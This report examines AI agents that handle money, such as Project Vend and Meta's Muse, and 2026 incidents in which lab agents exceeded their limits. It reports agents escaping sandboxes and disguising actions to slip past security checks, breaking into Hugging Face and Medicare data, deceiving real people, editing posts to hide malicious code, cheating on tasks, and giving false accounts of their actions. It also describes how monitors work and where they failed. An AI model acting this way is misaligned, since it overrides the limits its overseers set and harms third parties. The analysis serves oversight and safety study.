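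Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, explains that the company still withheld a payment interface from Claudius so that the agent would always check with a person before buying anything. This was a stronger control than an instruction to ask first, like the one Summer Yue gave OpenClaw, because Claudius had no tool for making payments itself.

Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a rule requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. But the company changed the model, tools and instructions in overlapping steps, so no one can tell from the results how much each change contributed. The customers, who were staff, were also growing tired of pressing for discounts. Even then, the shop could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

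Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. However, Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash's management.

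Both agents ran on the same model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared many blind spots. Claude Code's auto mode also has one model check another, and it did much better in Anthropic's tests, but its task was narrower. A reviewer can recognise a command that deletes a database more easily than a kind gesture that the business can't afford.

In the most instructive failure, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents each, worth $260. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the customer the difference. Cash cancelled the deal after an employee told the agents that a 1958 US law bans futures contracts on onions. Even if the contract had been legal, the shop could have owed more than its balance. If onions had reached $2 a pound, it would have owed $540. An agent that can make agreements may therefore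 commit its owner to paying much more later than its budget lets it spend now.

People had to step in on other occasions too. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the new manager. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir was the real chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to take back control. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal also found ways to get free goods when Anthropic gave them their own installation.

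Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits from publicity about agents. But the company described its agent's failures at length, and a company trying only to advertise would have had good reason to omit many of them.

### Agents that trade without asking

In *Project Deal*, a later Anthropic experiment, AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings in a Slack channel, and a person no longer approved each deal. Software selected agents in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a sale. The agents did not consult the people they represented, even during a bidding war.

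Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and employees exchanged goods based on the results of only one. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. The agents had more autonomy than Claudius because nobody could reject a sale beforehand. But they traded in a closed market among colleagues who had agreed to take part, so they could not send an employee's address to a stranger or pay a fraudulent shop.

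Andon Labs took the idea outside the office. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project had led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

### What Meta promised about Muse

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. A user sends it requests in an app or on WhatsApp, and it can fill in forms, book travel, send email and negotiate with other people. It continues working after the user closes the app. Most features are free, and heavy users can pay $20 or $100 a month. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists these protections:

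- Each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in Meta's data centres, with its own browser.
- A second agent called Sentinel runs on that machine, separated from Muse, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without its approval.
- Secure storage holds passwords and payment details, so Muse can use them without seeing them.
- Muse asks the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something.
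- Users choose what Muse can do in each service, such as reading email but not sending it, and can see a record of its actions.

Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a user can limit permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period. Meta executives said they did not want to ask users about every small action, because people might then approve requests without thinking. Anthropic had made the same argument when it introduced auto mode in March.

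Muse's design addresses several weaknesses that OpenClaw's users had encountered. OpenClaw kept passwords unencrypted on the user's computer, whereas Muse keeps them where the model can't read them. Because Sentinel is a separate program, it can still block an action if Muse loses an instruction. But, as with ChatGPT Agent, the virtual machine does not protect the user's accounts.

Sentinel also can't protect users from actions they have already permitted. If a user permits a whole class of actions, Muse can take any of them without asking again. Users' protection therefore depends as much on how well they understand these permissions as on how well Sentinel enforces them.

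### Matt Robb's keyboard

Less than three weeks after the launch, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. The agent accepted an offer, gave the buyer the address of Robb's building and arranged an evening pickup. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Robb learned of this only after the buyer had arrived.

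Robb wasn't there when the buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. The buyer sent several messages, and at 9:27 he received an automatic reply from Robb's account saying, "Yep I'm here!" He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologised to him, again from Robb's account.

The price Muse accepted is uncertain, but Mint's figure of $600 is probably wrong. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which describes Robb's screenshots, gives the asking price as 15 Canadian dollars, and Robb complained that Muse had agreed to a "lowball price". Mint also mentions an error in how the price appeared, which may explain its figure.

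Meta was sceptical at first. David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, wrote that Meta's investigations of similar reports had consistently found that Muse had followed instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already outside (Ana Maria Constantin, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, The Next Web, 2026).

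Both statements can be true. Robb had given Muse his building's address as a pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He thought Muse would answer questions about the keyboard but ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. After reviewing the records with Meta, he learned that the permission also covered a reply template containing the address. Singleton said the company had found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Robb said Meta planned to make the permission prompt clearer.

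Meta's answer is correct only in the narrow sense that Muse used access it had been granted and did not get around a restriction. But the prompt combined two decisions that most people would make separately. Agreeing to a price and inviting a stranger to one's home has far more consequences than telling them a keyboard is still available. Sentinel could have worked perfectly and still let every message through, because the controls treated them all as replies.

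Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him, and Muse agreed. This was only an instruction, like the rule that Yue's agent saved in its memory. Changing the "Allow Always" setting would be safer, because Sentinel could then stop a message whether or not Muse followed the rule.

### Reported tests of Hatch, and other complaints

The press had already reported similar problems inside Meta. On the day Muse was launched, Kumari, in *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*, summarised an investigation by the technology publication The Information into an agent that Meta's staff were testing under the codename Hatch. Kumari called it an upcoming product and did not use the name Muse, but its purpose and timing match. The reported incidents included these:

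- Hatch changed the password of an employee's account on a health-tracking website without permission, after gaining access to the employee's Gmail.
- It sent an email that the user had not approved.
- It transferred travel points from the bank Chase into a hospitality account instead of doing the expected task.
- It directed an employee to place an order on a scam website.
- It revealed a password stored in a Gmail account set up for the test.

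The password change shows why access to email can amount to control of other accounts. Many websites let people who have forgotten a password request a reset link by email, so an agent that can read the inbox can request the link and choose a new password without knowing the old one. Hatch may have done this, though the summary of the report doesn't describe the steps. Letting an agent read email but not send it would not prevent this kind of reset.

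Meta reportedly responded with a "hard gate" that makes the agent get approval before certain sensitive actions. It also added a vault for password-reset links and login codes, and checks for fraudulent websites. If the report is accurate, Meta found serious faults by testing the agent on its staff and fixed at least some of them before the public could use it. The published accounts don't give the number of tests, so outsiders can't calculate how often Hatch failed.

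Other complaints followed the release, including one from the journalist Jason Aten, who wrote that Muse had suggested a column based on his private text messages, though he remembered denying it access to them. Muse replied that it had seen only notifications. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* reports that Aten then found that a feature for copying his messages to Meta's servers was on. Muse's explanation is poor evidence of what happened, since a model can give a plausible but false account of its own actions. Aten's records are better evidence that the feature was on, but they don't show whether he turned it on by accident or Meta's software turned it on against his choice.

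TechRadar also reported that a security researcher had found a way to make Muse send a user's voice recordings to an attacker's server. Sentinel is supposed to examine everything that leaves the virtual machine, so if the finding is correct, Sentinel failed to detect the theft.

### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI introduced its own "always on" agents, called Dots, soon after Muse. They work inside ChatGPT and in workplace programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. The Los Angeles Times reports that, like Muse, they run on dedicated computers in the cloud rather than on the user's own machine.

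Both companies also say that a person must approve the most important actions. According to TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil*, OpenAI uses automated monitoring and restricts certain actions so that users approve major ones. The earlier ChatGPT Agent took the same approach, stopping at checkout for the user's input. But TechRadar describes the safeguards in general terms and for ChatGPT as a whole, whereas Meta has described a specific program that examines each outgoing action. Muse's design is therefore easier to evaluate, though this isn't evidence that Dots are less safe.

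The two agents may fail in different ways because of where people use them. An agent in Slack can send a confidential file to the wrong colleague, and the employer may suffer more than the person who set up the agent. Muse's users are more likely to harm themselves or the strangers they deal with. Robb's buyer, for example, lost an evening because of a permission he had never seen.

### How an agent pays

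Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet made by the payments company Stripe. Suppose a user asks it to buy a $300 flight from Boston to Seattle:

1. Muse finds the flight and prepares the order.
2. The user sees a request to allow or deny the purchase.
3. If the user allows it, Link creates a card number that works only once.
4. Muse gives the airline that number, and the user's real card details stay hidden.

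Muse can also fill in a shop's ordinary payment form in its browser or connect directly to shops that use Shopify. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* reports that every method first shows users an "Allow" or "Deny" choice, and that they can decline them all and pay on the shop's own website.

The user therefore authorises purchases, though perhaps not every one. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* says only that purchases "can require" approval, and Axios reports that Muse may proceed with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. If users could choose "Allow Always" for shopping, they might misjudge what it covered, as Robb did.

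The one-time card would stop someone who stole its number from the airline from making a second purchase, but it doesn't prevent mistaken purchases. If Muse had chosen the wrong date and the user pressed "Allow" without noticing, the card would still pay for the flight. The card can also pay a large bill, and Meta named no spending limit per purchase or per month in its announcement. Unless the user or the bank sets a limit, the main protection against overspending is the user's attention to the price.

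Meta's announcement gives more detail on who bears a loss. Muse is the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections, which include free cover for lost or damaged items, refunds after price drops and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. These protections are less help with a payment to a fraudulent shop or a transfer of travel points, neither of which is on Meta's list. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but a charge may not count as unauthorised if the cardholder gave the agent power to make it.

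Card companies want a more general way to prove what a customer agreed to. Visa, Mastercard and American Express are promoting competing systems, and in April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in, started a working group on agents, according to Forkast. Shops would benefit too, because they may have to refund an order they have already delivered if the customer never approved it.

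Some businesses don't want AI agents using their services. Amazon took legal action over Perplexity's Comet and later blocked Muse from shopping on its site. The restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

No reliable figure exists for the number or value of purchases that agents make. Stein's count of payment tools among MCP servers measures only what developers offer. Sales of Meta's own products would also be a poor guide. *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299* (Bell, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Meta began selling a gadget that people can buy only by asking their Muse agent. Because buyers had to use the agent, their purchases are weak evidence of whether people like to shop this way. The restriction does show that Meta was confident enough to make its agent the only way to buy one of its products.

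### A capped trial and a product with real accounts

Anthropic and Meta both let an agent handle money, but on very different terms:

| | Project Vend | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Money at risk | The shop's balance | The user's own money |
| Who pays the seller | A person | The agent, normally after the user approves |
| Whom the agent deals with | Mostly Anthropic's staff, who knew it was an AI | Any business or person it can reach |
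| Who watches | Staff of two companies who were studying the agent | The user, who may be asleep or at work |
| What a failure can cost | Stock, discounts and bad contracts | Money, points, control of accounts and private information |

Project Vend is good evidence that the models of 2025 weren't ready to manage money alone. They lost money to customers who just asked nicely, and in the second phase people still had to rescue them from illegal or foolish agreements, so Anthropic's decision to withhold payment was justified. The experiment is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable, although better reasoning alone may not remove an eagerness to please that came from training. The customers were also unusually determined to cheat the models, which might have done better in an ordinary shop.

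Muse shows that by September 2026 a major developer was willing to offer the public an agent with access to their money and accounts, but not that this access was safe. The known failures are individual reports, and it is unclear whether such failures are rare or common without knowing how many tasks Muse has completed. Meta's main safeguard for purchases is user approval, which people use badly in other settings. Shoppers may do better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved most of the dangerous commands, because a price is easier to understand than a programming command. But a prompt showing the right product and a fair price would not reveal that the shop is a scam, and Hatch reportedly recommended a scam shop.

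Users can recreate part of Project Vend's protection by giving an agent a prepaid card and a separate email account. The card would limit its spending, and the new inbox would contain no password reset links for the user's bank. The agent would be less useful, because much of what Meta advertises depends on Muse knowing its user's messages, plans and friends. A spending limit also doesn't protect information. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Los Angeles Times that users can withdraw an agent's access later but can't take back what it has already seen. The buyer of Robb's keyboard would have had his address even if Robb's agent had been given no money.

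## The laboratories' own agents in 2026

Meta's staff tried Hatch before the public could use Muse, and other developers also give new agents to their own employees first. Inside a laboratory, an agent may run on an unreleased model and work on the code for the next one. Developers may also test its safety with some of its safeguards off. Outsiders knew little about internal use until 2026, when developers published detailed figures and disclosed that some of their agents had entered other organisations' systems.

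### 30,000 agents at Anthropic

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic also rated Claude's role in its AI research on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, and found that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that the agent completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic found no measured work that Claude did with full autonomy.

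Supervision on this scale is mostly automatic. A program that Anthropic calls an online monitor checks every action on the platform before it goes ahead. In August it analysed more than 1 billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second program examines records of what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 of them a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person. Spending 10 seconds on each of a billion decisions would take staff about 2.8 million hours, so Anthropic could not run this many agents if people had to approve every step.

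The low block rate doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor let through. The monitor also seems to intervene much less readily than Claude Code's auto mode, whose reviewer wrongly blocked one in 250 harmless actions in an early test. That error rate is nearly 190 times the monitor's block rate for all actions, though part of the gap may come from what Anthropic counts as a decision. People still check some of the results, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck inside the company. But code review doesn't catch mistakes in what an agent did while writing the code.

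OpenAI's monitoring had gaps, according to METR researchers who tested it from inside the company. They estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from its more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. Anthropic itself is the source for the claim that it checks every action. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to let outside evaluators, who could test this claim, work inside it with access comparable to an employee's.

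### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI trained one of its internal models to work by itself for very long periods. In about May 2026, the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, the model often kept looking for a way around when a sandbox blocked it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

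In one evaluation, the model looked for a faster way to train a small language model. It was told to post its results only on Slack, but the public contest it was working on asks entrants to post on GitHub. After about an hour, the model got past the sandbox and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records credited it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised its actions to get around a security check. It told the user what it was trying to do about the check and said the same in its written reasoning.

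OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Most of its controls had judged one action at a time, so it added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long jobs. A similar weakness apparently led to the loss of Summer Yue's emails. OpenAI then restored limited access.

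OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, though OpenAI gave no rates. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. One of them was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on the machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

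OpenAI published this account on 20 July and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. A week before publication, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had finished attacking Hugging Face. The attack does not contradict OpenAI's statement, because it happened during an evaluation and the statement covered employees' use of one model.

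### The incidents compared

The best-documented incidents of 2026 differ in what the developers or testers meant to allow:

| Case | Access intended | Access the agents had | Safeguards reduced for the test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted: UK AI Security Institute, July | A simulated network to attack, and the live internet for finding tools | The live internet, without detailed limits | The developers' filters against hacking | 19 unsanctioned actions; no known harm |
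| Granted, then exceeded: Australian government websites, June | Searching for answers during an evaluation | Non-public data on some of the websites | None reported | Non-public Medicare statistics accessed |
| Mistaken: tests run with Irregular | Simulated targets and no internet | The live internet, through a configuration error | Some safeguards, in OpenAI's tests | Agents from four developers entered real systems |
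| Taken: Hugging Face, July | An isolated research environment | The internet, then Hugging Face's systems | Some of those used in OpenAI's products | Agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers |

### The UK test with live internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent tries to break in and find a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. AISI gave the agents access to the live internet so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse for hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

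In 10 of the runs, or 8 per cent, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to push for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent deceptive messages and files to real people. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

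Results varied too much by model for the 8 per cent to be a general failure rate. Both of the actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from one of its 35 runs. The other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have involved Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's 43 runs. The remaining five models took no unsanctioned actions in their combined 44 runs. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left instructions and accounts in public that later agents found and used.

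AISI blamed the misbehaviour on several things, including its own set-up. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond its intended limits, though agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models with safety training needed to be told. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions did name the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not.

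AISI published the exact instructions, and Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, concluded from them that the models had found loopholes without breaking any rules. This may be right about the wording, but no reasonable contractor would have taken permission to download tools as permission to deceive strangers. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, which is hard to explain as a simple misreading of the task. However, AISI is not certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world, so it may have made even those edits believing the exercise was fictional.

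A technical limit would have been more reliable than better instructions. Read-only access, like that of ChatGPT's first browsing plugin, would have let AISI's agents download tools but stopped them from posting code or sending messages by ordinary means. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It had no system for monitoring these runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

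### Australian government websites

On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model searching for answers during an evaluation accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The model evidently had web access, but the Australian government had not given it permission to see that data. As with the gym's waiting list, the agent went beyond the access it had been given. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the government the model had not accessed personal health records or other sensitive data.

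OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state websites, some of it non-public. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the Medicare breach was accidental and "not super-sophisticated", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He apologised and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The ease of the breach is a reason for the government to improve its defences, but it doesn't excuse the model's actions, because weak security doesn't give an agent permission to access the data.

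OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach caused as much anger as the breach itself. The company learnt of it in August and notified the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened, by emailing a publicly listed address. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first, but would now tell victims immediately even if its information was incomplete. He agreed that without the email, the government might never have discovered the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing that the warning was then delayed within the government in Canberra.

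OpenAI is searching for more cases in records that go back to November 2025. According to Information Age, the review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many runs the company has reviewed.

### Tests left online by mistake

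Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, ran exercises in which agents were supposed to attack simulated targets with no internet connection. A configuration error left the testing environment connected. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) and OpenAI describe what followed:

- Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model.
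- A Google Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test in May.
- A Meta model broke into another company's service and made changes to its internal systems. Meta has not named the company or explained the changes.
- An OpenAI model broke into a real website and used login details it had found to operate the site.

Each developer blamed the configuration error. In OpenAI's case, the target's invented name happened to match a real web address. The model had been told that it had no internet access, so it apparently treated the real website as part of the exercise. The same kind of coincidence occurred with Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's cases. Attacking what the instructions describe as a simulation is much weaker evidence of disobedience than deceiving people to get code approved.

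OpenAI reports that the related incidents at other laboratories came from the same testing environment, so one contractor's error can explain most of the four developers' cases. Still, all four relied on that contractor to isolate some of their most capable models, and evidently none discovered in time that the isolation had failed. Press reports have also confused mistakes with escapes. Anadolu, for example, wrote that Anthropic's models had "escaped" their testing environments, although someone had left the connection open.

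### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI intended to keep its test isolated, but its agents got out. In July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced some of the safeguards it uses in its products, according to Paubox.

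The attack ran from 8 to 13 July, according to Tom's Guide, which cites reports by METR and OpenAI. The agents used one of OpenAI's internal systems as an unauthorised message board, coordinated with one another and found a way onto the internet. They had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of information about the test, and eventually ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets. MyJoyOnline reports that they also used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services.

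Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, without naming OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged its part nearly a week later, saying the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had gone to extreme lengths to reach their goal. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Reports 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Hack by AI Agents*.

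OpenAI conceded in its report on the attack that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026). One possible signal appeared on a German wiki, where OpenAI's agents had set up another message board. When moderators began deleting its pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site. The researchers who uncovered the episode concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably noticed and shut the agents down. The evidence is circumstantial, but if they are right, OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face that its agents were organising on outside websites, and apparently told nobody.

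The agents also cheated on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motivations of AI agents, thought this suggested a deeper problem. An agent in a hacking test might break into the wrong system because its whole task is to break into systems, but that doesn't explain why an agent would cheat on an ordinary problem.

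### Earlier commitments and later practice

The 2021 WebGPT paper recommended requiring stronger proof of safety for web access as models became more capable. The recommendation was not a binding promise, but it anticipated quite closely what went wrong. AISI admits that it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

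OpenAI's precautions grew over the years, but unevenly. Before the Hugging Face attack, its monitoring concentrated on the reinforcement learning of its most advanced models and on employees' use of them, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, were taking an evaluation. OpenAI's formal policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In August the company said it would rewrite the policy, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) presents the announcement as an admission that the rules were out of date.

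Proving that a model is safe requires tests that are themselves risky. Leaving the model's filters on may understate what it could do for a criminal who got around them, but turning them off leaves the barrier between the test and the outside world as the main protection. AISI had chosen to leave that barrier open, Irregular had left it open by mistake, and OpenAI's was too weak. The tests are still worth running, since they found dangerous behaviour before the public could use the models in that condition. But testers need the strongest isolation when they weaken a model's other safeguards.

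Anthropic's public position also changed within weeks. In mid-August it cited its 186-page risk report to argue that its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By the end of the month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* disclosed that Anthropic had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

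### What OpenAI paused

On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, a model then in development, wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused some training for two weeks (Forlini 2026, *Fortune*), and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these restrictions to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

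The company also isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. The new rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff are expected to pause the work if the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical boundary and they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

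An hour is a fast response for people, but agents can do a lot in that time. If all of Anthropic's billion decisions in August came from its 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour. At that rate, 700 agents would make more than 30,000 decisions in the hour before staff had to stop them. The monitoring also includes reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, and OpenAI's own research found that this doesn't catch all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent.

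The stricter rules did not prevent another incident in September, when a research model got limited internet access by exploiting a configuration error that staff had made. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and suspended evaluations and internal work in which those models used tools.

In July, 1,378 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Competition had not made a pause impossible, however, as OpenAI stopped alone in September, though only for 11 days.

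### What resumed

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October. It now bars internet access while those models are in training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI had earlier let WebGPT use the live web during training.

Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and improved its ability to shut agents down. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it also says the agents found no route to the internet that was trivial to exploit while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are harder to find may still exist, and the long-running model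 had shown that an agent may spend an hour looking for one.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). As of December 2026, OpenAI is not known to have changed its restrictions since, and Anthropic is not known to have announced that it has restarted its outside cyber evaluations.

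AISI now also requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is building monitors that can block an agent's actions during a run. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that OpenAI has begun publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, starting with six cases. OpenAI has also asked California to legally require developers to monitor their models during training and evaluation.

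OpenAI's restrictions applied to research and internal use, not to the agents it sells. On 29 September, two days before the pause ended, it launched Dots for some paying subscribers. This gave them agents that could work around the clock while OpenAI did not trust its best models to use tools inside its own laboratory. The two decisions may be consistent, since the pause covered only its most capable models and a product has safeguards that researchers sometimes turn off.

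### Do the incidents show "rogue AI"?

John Thickstun, the computer scientist who warned against calling every such case "rogue AI", accepts that agents sometimes reach their goals in ways nobody intended, but says this is still far from the science-fiction scenario in which AI rapidly improves until people can't control it. He also told Anadolu that company hype can attract investment and influence the debate over regulation, and that OpenAI could benefit from rules that put the largest companies at the centre of oversight.

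Some people suspected that the Hugging Face attack was a marketing stunt, but Bruce Schneier doubts that publicity explains the incidents, because similar behaviour then appeared in AISI's tests. He compares the agents to genies and argues that they mean no harm and act on their own understanding. In his view, greater autonomy is more dangerous because it lets an agent do more on the basis of a misunderstanding.

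Yoshua Bengio draws the more radical conclusion from the escapes that better containment is no substitute for stopping the development of more capable systems. He traces unintended goals to reinforcement learning, so he would expect some agents to keep cheating even after developers repair the sandboxes. Ladish's observation about cheating on ordinary tasks supports Bengio's diagnosis, though it doesn't show how common such cheating is.

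The facts fit Thickstun's narrower claim better than his suspicion of hype. In the cases with a published explanation, the agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them, and AISI found no attempt to break out of its sandbox or attack its own systems. Hype is a less likely explanation because AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI admitted responsibility. OpenAI also waited weeks to tell Australia about a breach for which it later had to apologise publicly, and a company seeking publicity is unlikely to first notify the victim through a general email address, as OpenAI did.

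The phrase "rogue AI" can also distract from the people who granted the access. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, argued after the Hugging Face attack that the real story was "economics, geopolitics and governance", according to Scimex (2026). People chose to switch off the filters, open or neglect the network connections, and run hundreds of agents with too little supervision. But those choices don't fully explain what happened, because models behaved differently in the same set-up. Five of the seven models AISI tested took no unsanctioned action, while Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about one run in five.
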